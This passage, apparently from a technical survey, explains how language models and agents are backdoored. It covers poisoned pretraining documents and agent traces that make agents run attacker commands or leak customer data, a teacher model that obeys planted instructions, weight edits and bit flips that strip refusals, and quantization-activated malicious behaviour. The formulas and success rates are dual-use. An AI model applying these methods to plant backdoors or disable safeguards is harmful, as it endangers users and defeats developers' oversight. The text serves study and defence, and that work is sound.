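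Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration imitates a chat log in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. Because an attacker can't know how the developer will format conversations, the researchers used 32 public formats and left out the one their own agent would use. A declaration states the rule as a fact in an ordinary document, such as a note on a routine software change that mentions in passing that a certain file path now requires the command. A language model wrote these documents on 10,000 technical topics and in many styles so that the rule would not become tied to one setting.

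They also compared two triggers. One is a rare string, which the attacker has to plant, as in Kerkoporta. The other is any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths already exist on that company's machines, and an employee may type one into a request without any help from the attacker.

With declarations, the fully trained agents produced the payload at these rates (averages of three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets):

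| Model size | Trigger | At least once in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Ordinary path | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0–1.7%) |
| 1.7B | Ordinary path | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4B | Ordinary path | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| 0.6B | Rare string | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0–0.2%) |
| 1.7B | Rare string | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0–1.1%) |
| 4B | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

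Demonstrations did much worse. At 4B they reached 3.2% in 32 attempts with ordinary paths and nothing measurable with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training contains many conversations that can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way, but nothing that contradicts a supposed fact about a file path. They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, filtering will be difficult, because a dull technical note is much harder to spot in a web corpus than a fake chat log.

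The headline figures of 92.7% and 10.5% count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts at it contained the payload. Hu and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but the 32 attempts were all at the same prompt. If every attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance, at least one would succeed on

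1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts, and on most of the others even 32 tries achieved nothing. For someone who wants to know what one request to the agent risks, the single-attempt figures are the relevant ones. At 50.9% for ordinary paths, they are alarming enough.

Some of the difference between the two triggers (92.7% versus 10.5%) may come from the tasks used to test them. The test prompts with ordinary paths were requests to set something up, and the published example asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. In the tests for false triggers, the trained agents never produced the payload on a standard set of command-line requests, and did so in at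 most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. However, neither set contains setup requests that mention another company's paths, where one would expect false triggers of the ordinary-path backdoor.

Capability tests did not reveal the poison. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. At the end of training, the models poisoned with declarations matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of command-line tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Testing for the payload before post-training would also have missed most of the problem. With the rare string, the 4B models produced the payload on 0.4% of prompts after pretraining, when they had not yet learned the chat format, and on 13.1% after fine-tuning taught them the format.

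### What carries over to larger models

Success rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Three sizes, all small, are weak evidence for this, especially as success in the three runs at 1.7B ranged from 24% to 84%. Some evidence also suggests that larger models are less vulnerable. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, again with 0.1% of tokens poisoned, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the resulting bias, and the two largest kept less than 15%. When the poisoned text was plain prose without question-and-answer labels, the format closest to a declaration, the largest model showed no measurable bias afterwards.

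The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other. Graf and colleagues planted a slight preference by repeating 40 short texts, whereas Hu and colleagues planted an exact command in hundreds of thousands of different documents. A specific rule that post-training never touches may last better than a general preference, or the variety of the documents may matter, but nobody has tested these explanations separately.

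It is also unclear whether the success of an attack on agents depends only on the number of poisoned documents. A poison rate of 0.1% here means about 500,000 documents, and at the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to comment on some 380 million pages to get that many into the training data. With 250 documents, the number that was enough to produce gibberish, the agents did not produce the payload in any of five runs. With 2,500, a 4B agent produced it at least once on 1.4% of rare-string prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. At 50,000 documents, a 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% in 32 attempts, but a 4B model trained on 100 billion tokens reached only 0.8%. If only the number mattered, the larger model should have done at least as well. But these are single runs, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied a great deal.

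Each test also consisted of one request and one response, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would work in the middle of a long task.

### Poisoned records of agents at work

Fine-tuning sets for agents are much smaller than web corpora and often come from third parties. They consist of traces, step-by-step records of what an agent observed and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of poisoning some of these traces. (They also tested base models that arrive with a backdoor, and found that the backdoor largely survived clean fine-tuning.) They used two benchmarks: τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests with tools, and WebArena, in which it does tasks on websites. In both, the payload was a call that sent the user's data or goal to the attacker's server. The agent had a legitimate tool for contacting outside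 addresses, so the call itself was not unusual.

In the direct attack, the attacker supplies the training data. For τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model work through retail tasks and kept about 4,000 successful traces. In the poisoned versions, a tool result contains the trigger, a harmless-looking notice, and the agent next sends out the customer's details, then finishes the task as usual. For WebArena, they copied examples from a public set of about 45,000, hid the trigger in the page where a human visitor wouldn't see it, and changed the action that followed. They also kept the original examples, which served as counterfactuals like Kerkoporta's.

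They then fine-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100, equal to 2.5% of the clean set, gave 97%. On WebArena, the attack began to work at 225 examples (0.5%) and reached 99% at 454 (1%). The steep jump between 80 and 100 traces on τ-Bench might occur at a different number in another training run, since *SilentCall*'s runs varied widely near their own threshold.

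The threshold is far below those of *SilentCall* and Kerkoporta, probably in part because the τ-Bench agents faced new tasks in the same shop they had trained on. When Boisvert and colleagues tested models poisoned at 5% on airline tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model still leaked data 82% of the time, but the success rate for the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 47% to 1%. Larger models were no safer, as those with 14 and 32 billion parameters leaked data in over 99% of retail trials at the same poison rate.

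The trigger's wording also affected how often the attack worked. On WebArena at a 5% poison rate, a trigger of about 100 tokens of plausible prose worked 98% of the time, while random identifiers of the same length worked 8% of the time. Random identifiers needed much more poisoned data to become reliable.

Fine-tuning on data with 5% poison raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on the retail tasks from 22.6% to 35.4%. Clean data raised it to 41.7%, but a developer with only the poisoned dataset would have no clean run to compare with and would probably be pleased with the improvement.

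### Misleading the teacher

Many developers generate their own traces instead of buying them. They let a strong "teacher" model work on websites or with tools, record what it does, keep the runs that look successful and train a smaller "student" on them. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison this process without access to the dataset. The attacker controls a page or tool that the teacher is likely to use, and places instructions there telling any AI agent to send data to a certain address. If the teacher follows the instructions, its record contains an example of an agent reading this text and leaking data, and the student learns from that example.

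On WebArena, the training data came from an existing method in which one model explores websites, a second works out what task each run accomplished, and a third judges whether the run makes sense. A poisoned run had to get past the second and third models to enter the dataset. Of about 54,000 examples, 1,242 (2.3%) were poisoned. On τ-Bench, a compromised tool produced 200 poisoned traces out of 4,000.

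Boisvert and colleagues tested whether this attack is simply prompt injection, since the attacker's text contains instructions and the student sees the same text at test time. Before training, the student obeyed the text in 17% of cases on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. After training on the poisoned traces, it obeyed in 100% and 91.65% of cases, respectively.

So the attack changes the model's weights, and the change remains after the attacker's page is gone from the training environment. But comparing the student before and after fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the poison, because fine-tuning also raised the share of tasks the WebArena student solved from 0.6% to about 16%. The original model may have failed to carry out injected instructions because it could barely operate a browser, so some of the rise in attack success may come from general competence. A student trained only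 on clean traces would have been a better baseline.

The result is also narrower than a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger. Every test used the full set of instructions, so it remains unknown whether a fragment that tells the agent nothing would be enough. If the instructions are necessary, a defence that detects injected instructions while the agent runs could still catch the attack. The tests showed that training can make a model obey one injection almost every time. This goes beyond prompt injection because it lets an attacker turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works, in every copy of the student.

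### Screening the data

Boisvert and colleagues ran the poisoned datasets through four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples flagged, followed by the share of clean samples flagged:

| Guardrail model | Direct attack, WebArena | Direct attack, τ-Bench | Misled teacher, WebArena | Misled teacher, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
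| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

All four failed against direct poisoning. The text in the traces is innocuous, and a call to an outside address looks innocuous too unless one notices that the customer never asked for it. GPT-OSS-Safeguard's high figures on τ-Bench mostly reflect the addresses and card numbers that any customer-service record contains.

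AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena samples from the misled teacher and flagged no clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues point out that the remaining samples, about 380, still exceed the 225 at which direct poisoning began to work. This matters if the developer deletes only the flagged samples and trains on the rest. But a developer who finds more than 800 samples flagged for the same text, with no false alarms, would more likely ask where they came from and discard everything from that source.

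Other recent tests of content screening gave similar results. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), Qwen3Guard removed between 0.4% and 0.6% of the poisoned conversations, and two sets of word-based rules removed none. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned ones.

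A different approach is to ignore what an example says and measure how it would change the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the gradient that each example produces in the model's final layer, which is a matrix showing how training on that example would adjust the weights there. They take the k largest singular values of this matrix, σ₁ to σ_k, which measure how strongly the adjustment points in each of its main directions. With p_j = σ_j / (σ₁ + … + σ_k), the score is

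H = −(1 / log k) Σ p_j log p_j

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and near 1 if the adjustment is spread evenly. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher, because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and payload from them. On four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, the method flagged every poisoned example, and models trained on the rest never produced the payload.

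It also flagged many clean examples. On one dataset, the published scores imply that only 53% to 58% of the flagged examples were poisoned. Discarding those clean examples is acceptable if clean data is plentiful. The larger uncertainty is whether the method works on agents. In these tests, the payload was always the same odd sentence with a link, added to a short answer. In a poisoned agent trace, the payload is one tool call among many in a long record, so the gradient for the whole record may look much like a clean record's.

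Developers can also control where data comes from, which doesn't require them to recognise the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from a page's main text, trusting pages less if anyone can post on them, and comparing copies of a page over time to find later additions. For traces, developers can similarly record which pages and tools the teacher used in each run. If one turns out to be compromised, they can remove every trace that involved it, including those that no filter flagged.

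## Changing weights directly, in the file or in memory

Someone who can write to a model's checkpoint can pick a small number of weights and calculate new values for them, which is called weight editing. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead supplies examples, and a training algorithm determines which weights change. Weight editing often takes minutes, needs little or no training data and leaves most of the model unchanged. Researchers first developed it to correct facts that a model had learned wrongly.

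### A layer as a store of facts

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each with a feed-forward block. In the older GPT models, this block has two matrices. The first turns the token's current representation into a vector k. The second, W, turns k into an output v = Wk, which the block adds to the representation. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat W as a store that maps keys to values, where the key k identifies what the text is about and the value v encodes what the model has learned about it.

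To find where the model recalls facts, they gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the subject of each, so that the model tended to stop giving the right answer. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. At the last token of the subject's name, the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had an average effect of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the attention mechanism.

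Their editing method, rank-one model editing (ROME), makes one such block return a new value v* for one key k*:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

For example, an edit might make the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. The key k* is what the layer computes at the end of the words "Space Needle", averaged over several random lead-in texts. The value v* is an output that would make the model answer "Paris". ROME finds v* by optimisation, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what the Space Needle is. Wk* is the layer's current output, so v* − Wk* is the correction needed. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying by its inverse C⁻¹ turns the edit away from directions that those keys use heavily. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a matrix of the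 same shape as W. The denominator scales the result so that W′k* equals v* exactly.

Every other key k also receives some of the correction, in the proportion

k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

For example, if keys are two-dimensional, k* = (1, 1), and C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, then ordinary text uses the first direction much more than the second. An ordinary key (1, 0) receives a tenth of the correction, but would receive half if the edit ignored C. This smaller correction to ordinary keys is why someone can insert a false fact without visibly damaging the rest of the model.

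### From one false fact to a trigger

In its 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, the security company Mithril Security used ROME to edit the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J so that it would output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded the edited model to the model hub Hugging Face under an account name one letter short of the original developer's. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *Lazare, veni foras* that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

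A single false fact is of limited use to an attacker, who would rather have a trigger that works in any text. ROME can't provide this directly because the layer computes a different key for the same trigger word depending on what surrounds it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, therefore collected many keys for one trigger. They took 15 examples of a task, inserted the trigger at a random place in each and computed the key at that position, along with a value that would produce the attacker's answer. The edit to W is then

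Δ = R_b K_bᵀ(C + K_b K_bᵀ)⁻¹ + R_c K_cᵀ(C + K_c K_cᵀ)⁻¹

where K_b contains the trigger's keys and R_b the corrections they need. The second term does the same for the clean versions of the examples, to keep the model's normal performance on the task. They spread the edit over three neighbouring layers and applied the examples in small batches, because the samples interfered with each other when used all at once.

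On GPT-2 XL, the edit took two minutes and made the model label every triggered film review as negative. When the model was fine-tuned on the same 15 examples instead, the attack worked 74% of the time, and scores on an unrelated question-answering test fell by about a quarter. The edited model's accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 86.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Without them it stayed at 57.8%, but that is so close to chance for two labels that it is weak evidence about side effects. The backdoor still worked on at least 89% of triggered reviews after fine-tuning on the task's full clean training set.

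These payloads were a label, a particular word or a negative tone. An agent's harness needs an exact tool call, but Zeng and colleagues point out that such edits give less control over individual tokens as the target text gets longer. The methods may also be dated, since Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security found that weight-editing attacks that succeed on earlier models have less effect on modern open ones.

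### Why a forced opening word is not enough

Some attackers want a trigger that makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. Earlier edits linked the trigger to an agreeable first word such as "Sure" so that the model would go on to comply. This often fails because the edit controls only the opening, and the model chooses each later token based on all the text before it. The parts of the model that recognise harmful requests still work, so after a few words it may refuse or give harmless advice on a related subject.

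In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a method for scoring whether an answer provides what was asked. When triggered, a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model altered by an earlier attack, JailbreakEdit, opened agreeably in about 56% of cases but gave a harmful answer in only 27%.

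Their own method, SteerEdit, changes the model's internal state instead of its first word. They averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) over harmless prompts, did the same for harmful ones, and took the difference as a direction z that points from refusing towards complying. Other researchers had already shown that adding such a direction while the model runs can switch off refusals. But this requires control of the software that runs the model, which someone who only publishes a checkpoint doesn't have. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for new weights W′ that would have the same effect whenever the trigger was present:

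- W′K = WK + αZ, where K contains keys from prompts with the trigger, every column of Z is the direction z, and α sets the strength of the push;
- W′K₀ = WK₀, where K₀ contains keys from prompts without the trigger.

The second condition means that the change Δ = W′ − W must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0. The edit may only use directions in which ordinary keys have no component, called the null space. If ordinary keys all lay in a plane, for example, the edit could respond only to how far a key lies outside that plane. Real keys have a small component in almost every direction, so Yin and colleagues treated the least-used directions as empty. The protection is therefore approximate and depends on how well the sample represents what users ask.

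With SteerEdit, the triggered Llama-3 model again began by agreeing in about 56% of cases, but now it gave a harmful answer in 53.5%. Since the two attacks produced initial agreement about equally often, nearly all of the improvement came from what the model wrote next. Across the three models tested, SteerEdit succeeded on 46% to 60% of StrongREJECT's requests. Without the trigger, the edited Llama-3 model gave harmful answers to 2.3% of requests, compared with 1.4% for the original. Yin and colleagues tested single answers, not agents. A lasting shift might matter even more for agents because a harmful job can take dozens of steps.

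### Abliteration

Many people remove refusals openly. Abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", is an edit that deletes the refusal direction from a model's weights. Its users include security testers and novelists whose legitimate requests a model keeps turning down, as well as people with worse intentions. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length one. For each matrix W whose output feeds into the model's running representation of the text, the edit is

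W′ = W − r rᵀW

The term r rᵀW is the part of W's output that lies along r. After the edit, rᵀW′ = 0, so none of these matrices can add anything to the refusal direction, whatever the input. No trigger is involved. Yin and colleagues included abliteration in their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with a version of SteerEdit that lacked the null-space condition:

| Edit | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger | Share of general performance kept |
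|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | 85.8% | 82.0% | 56.0% |
| SteerEdit | 53.5% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| SteerEdit without the null-space condition | 65.5% | 63.7% | 61.2% |

The null-space condition thus makes SteerEdit a backdoor rather than a clumsier abliteration. The 56% for abliteration is surprisingly low. Arditi and colleagues, who introduced the technique in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), reported little effect on other abilities, so the damage probably depends on how carefully someone abliterates the model.

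Abliterated models also make it easier to hide other tampering, as in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, because people who download them expect the weights to differ from the official release.

### A tool call in seven neurons

Zeng and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research or on its AI Red Team, went from facts and refusals to agent actions. Their method, Lazarus, edits the last feed-forward block of a modern model. There, the block's output is a sum over thousands of neurons. Neuron n adds its own fixed vector dₙ, multiplied by an activation that depends on the input h:

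aₙ(h) = silu(gₙ · h)(uₙ · h)

The silu function is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so gₙ acts as a gate. If gₙ · h is strongly negative, the neuron contributes almost nothing.

Many neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. In Qwen3.6-27B, Zeng and colleagues could switch off 128 carefully chosen neurons in the last block with little effect on average. Lazarus repurposes some of these neurons to produce a payload. A seven-token payload uses seven neurons. The first opens its gate when the trigger is in the context and pushes the model towards the first token of the payload. The second opens when the context contains both the trigger and that first token, and pushes the model towards the second token, and so on. The attacker can calculate suitable weights for g, u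 and d directly, or refine them with a short round of training that changes only these neurons.

They tested this on three models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, with a harmless command as the payload. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last block, using 7 examples with the trigger and 16 without. The attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time, whether the trigger was in the user's request or turned up during the task. In the second setting, the payload appeared in none of the 2,169 sessions without a trigger. The attack worked less often on Qwen3.6-27B, succeeding 51% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

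The success rates come from recorded sessions. Zeng and colleagues stopped each session where the payload should begin and checked whether the model predicted every payload token, given the correct tokens before it. For a model that always picks its most likely token, this amounts to producing the payload. But many agents sometimes pick less likely tokens, and a real agent would also have to reach the trigger first. When the team tried to make a single edit produce the right command format for three harnesses, success fell to 26% and 75% for two formats used in making the edit and 40% for one that wasn't. So far, Lazarus is less dependable across harnesses than Kerkoporta, although it needs far less data.

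The edit had only a small effect on normal work. Qwen3.6-27B completed 46.6% of the tasks on a command-line benchmark before the edit and 42.0% after it. The benchmark had 88 tasks, each attempted once, so the difference is four tasks and could easily be chance. All three models use all their weights for every token, unlike Kimi K2.5, so these experiments don't show how well the method would work on a model of that kind.

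### Asking an AI model to make the edit

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, discovered the central idea of Lazarus, which is that dormant neurons can be edited one by one and chained together. People then spent months turning this into a tested method. By November, researchers were asking models to do the whole job.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) follows up a report by Takehi and colleagues at MIT on what they call weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model reads and changes another network's weights according to a description in words, without a training algorithm. According to the paper, one of the report's examples is a small language model whose score on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1% after an edit to 0.016% of its weights.

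Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirmed the main results but found that they applied more narrowly than they had seemed to. They cite an analysis showing that the maths edit mostly stopped the model from repeating itself in loops. In their own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of small networks that played the video game Breakout well. Two AI models could translate the network back into code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested, so Astra had evidently designed a simple program (track the ball, move the paddle under it) and translated it into weights. No such program exists for recognising handwritten digits, and Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy on that task, while simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%.

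This limitation is less reassuring for security than for other uses, because a backdoor is a very simple program that produces a fixed output when a fixed condition is met.

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five AI models the weights of three networks and asked for a backdoor in each. The editors had no examples from the task, couldn't run the network and couldn't compute gradients. The targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, a larger one that classifies photographs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model that sorted news articles into four subjects. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on clean inputs:

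| Editor | Digits (95.0% before) | Photographs (92.0% before) | News articles (94.8% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 90.5% | 100% / 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 83.5% | 0.9% / 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 85.8% | 0.9% / 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 69.5% | 3.5% / 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% / 95.0% | 1.3% / 91.6% | 1.0% / 94.8% |

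Astra changed six weights in the digit network and about 119,000 (0.02%) in the language model. It was the only editor to succeed with the language model. The other four left the attack success rate at or near its starting value, and two badly damaged the model's accuracy. The table shows how the returned networks behaved, but not how often an attacker's request would succeed, because Wang and colleagues had no complete record of attempts. The language model test was also very different from making an agent write a command in the middle of a task, because the model only had to choose among four labels and the trigger was always at the end of the article.

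In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the AI editors more help and harder targets. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 put backdoors into five vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Three check images for unsafe content, and two answer questions about documents. The editors could run the target model thousands of times and received scores from a private test set, but the rules forbade training. The editors also had to design the trigger, a pattern that changes each pixel's brightness by at most 4 levels, too little for a person to notice.

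The moderation models then rated 93% to 100% of triggered unsafe images as safe, and their accuracy on clean images changed by no more than two percentage points. The document models gave the attacker's chosen answer on 78% to 100% of triggered images. Most failures were on tall, narrow images such as till receipts. Edits to the moderation models changed 0.0003% to 0.023% of the weights, and every run cost less than $30. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight runs.

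The editors arrived at much the same design as Lazarus to make a moderation model output a fixed verdict. A detector at the start of the vision component sets a flag when the trigger pattern is present, and a row of little-used neurons then produces the answer one token at a time. With another model, Mythos instead edited the vision component so that the rest of the model processed any image containing the trigger as a blank grey one, which it correctly classified as safe.

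Dabholkar and colleagues also tested whether quantization would remove these backdoors, and concluded that it either leaves them working or ruins the model. One backdoor survived intact at both 4 and 8 bits. Several other edited models gave garbled or wrong answers to clean inputs once quantized, which the unedited models did not, so a developer who sees this has reason to be suspicious. In one moderation model, however, 4-bit quantization removed the backdoor and left 98% of answers to clean inputs unchanged, which contradicts their conclusion. An AI auditor that could read the weights but had no clean copy for comparison flagged every edited model and no clean one, though the test included only seven edited models.

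None of these experiments involved an agent taking actions, and AI editors succeeded only in changing models with at most about 4 billion parameters. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of weight-space programming, concludes that AI models still lack the precision to repair large language models without serious side effects. An attacker who wants to edit a large model today would do better with a purpose-built method like Lazarus. It is hard to say how long this will remain true. Goworek and colleagues found that the strongest models of late 2025 could barely read weights and could not write them, but Astra wrote working networks less than a year later.

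### Flipping bits in memory

A model can also change after the server has loaded it, and checking the file's hash or signature won't detect this. An insider who controls the server can overwrite the weights in memory. Someone without that access may be able to cause errors in the memory chips.

How much damage one wrong bit does depends on which bit it is. Many models store each weight in the 16-bit format bfloat16, with one bit for the sign s, eight for the exponent E and seven for the fraction f. The number is

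(−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + f/128)

For 0.5, the sign and fraction are zero and E is 126, because 2⁻¹ = 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the first bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last bit of the exponent only doubles the weight to 1, and flipping the last bit of the fraction changes it to about 0.504. Nearly all weights in a language model are smaller than 1, so the top exponent bit is almost always zero and flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. One such weight can make everything else its layer computes negligible. An attacker who only wants to break a model therefore needs just one such flip, but changing the model's behaviour requires choosing bits with more moderate effects.

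Rowhammer causes such flips from software. Ordinary memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in closely packed rows. Reading one row repeatedly disturbs the neighbouring rows, and some of their cells can lose enough charge to flip before the chip next refreshes them. Kim and colleagues described the effect in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) and found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The attacker never writes to the victim's memory but has to run a program that uses the same chips, for example as another customer on a shared cloud machine. Only some cells are weak enough to flip, usually in just one direction, so the attacker also has to get the weight bit they want to change stored in a cell that flips the right way.

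Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that bit-flip attacks work on that memory too. The researchers produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a weight cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker and victim share the GPU in this attack. Nvidia responded by advising customers to turn on error-correcting memory.

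In *PrisonBreak* (2024), Coalson, Woo and colleagues searched for the bits that most affect refusals. Flipping 5 to 25 of them made ten open models comply with 80% to 98% of harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. In a later version, they carried out the whole attack on a GPU using Rowhammer, and five models complied with 69% to 91% of harmful requests. The attacker has to know the weights to choose the bits, which is easy with an open-weight model. The altered model complies without a trigger. The attack resembles abliteration carried out in memory, and its effect lasts until someone reloads the model from a clean file.

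Bit flips can also create a backdoor, at least in image classifiers. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), Li, Meng and colleagues flip one bit in a network's last layer, which ties one internal feature strongly to the class they want. The trigger is an image pattern designed to activate that feature. Planting a tool call this way would be much harder. Lazarus replaces three vectors of several thousand weights for each of its seven neurons, or tens of thousands of weights in all, whereas the published Rowhammer attacks on GPUs flip a few dozen bits at most.

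Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with each block of data. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit per block and detects two, so it stops the isolated flips seen in GPUHammer, but three or more flips in the same block can get past it. On the A6000, turning ECC on slows models by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. Data-centre GPUs normally come with ECC enabled, but owners of workstation cards often have to turn it on themselves. Operators can also stop running strangers' programs on the GPU that holds the model, since all these Rowhammer attacks need that access.

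## Backdoors that switch on after quantization, fine-tuning or a change of hardware

Developers rarely run a model exactly as they downloaded it. They quantize it to save memory, fine-tune it on their own examples, merge it with other models, or test it on a cloud server and run it on a laptop. An attacker can prepare weights that behave well as published and badly after one of these routine changes. The attack can include a trigger in the input but doesn't need one. Tests of the published file can then be accurate for that file and still miss the bad behavior, which appears only after the change.

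### Rounding to a malicious model

Quantization stores many different weights as the same value. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.08, and a made-up format can store only −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 times that maximum. The available values are −0.08, −0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.08. A weight of 0.037 becomes 0.04, and so does any other weight between 0.02 and 0.06. Someone can therefore change this weight from 0.037 to 0.022 or 0.058 without changing the quantized model. The change does affect what the full-precision model computes.

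More generally, let s be the largest magnitude in the block and α₁ < α₂ < … the multiples that the format can store. A weight w that rounds to sαⱼ can move anywhere within

s(αⱼ₋₁ + αⱼ)/2 < w < s(αⱼ + αⱼ₊₁)/2

as long as the weight that sets s doesn't change.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, extended this idea from small image classifiers to language models. They fine-tuned a model to behave maliciously and calculated the interval within which each weight could move without changing its quantized value. They then trained the full-precision model to behave well, moving any weight that left its interval back inside. The repaired model is guaranteed to quantize to the same malicious model. To cover one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats at once, they kept each weight within the overlap of its three intervals.

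One of their payloads made quantized models write insecure code. The 3-billion-parameter StarCoder originally wrote secure code in 70.5% of tests, which covered four kinds of Python vulnerability. After the attack, it did so in 82.6% of tests at full precision and in 3% to 7% once quantized. For Microsoft's Phi-2, the figures were 78.2% originally, 98.0% after the attack and about 20% once quantized. A developer who compared the full-precision models would probably have preferred the tampered ones. Other payloads worked less reliably. They made quantized models mention a fast-food brand in up to 75% of answers or refuse up to 39% of harmless requests.

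An attacker can change the weights more in some models than in others. One large weight in a block raises s, which widens the interval for every other weight in the block. Egashira and colleagues found that Phi-2's intervals were almost twice as wide as those of the 1-billion-parameter StarCoder, and they also achieved a larger gap between full-precision and quantized behaviour in Phi-2. They tested no models above 7 billion parameters, and they tested single answers rather than agents.

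*Mind the Gap* (2025), by the same group, extends the attack to GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers. GGUF's common formats use a more complex calculation to set their scales, so the simple intervals above no longer apply. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) returns to the simpler formats and changes the training that inserts the bad behaviour and then hides it.

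Egashira and colleagues also tried to defend against the attack by adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing. With the right amount, the quantized Phi-2 wrote secure code 97.5% of the time instead of 18.5%, and its coding ability did not suffer. A tenth of that noise left most of the attack in place, and ten times as much ruined the model.

### When the user's own training is the trigger

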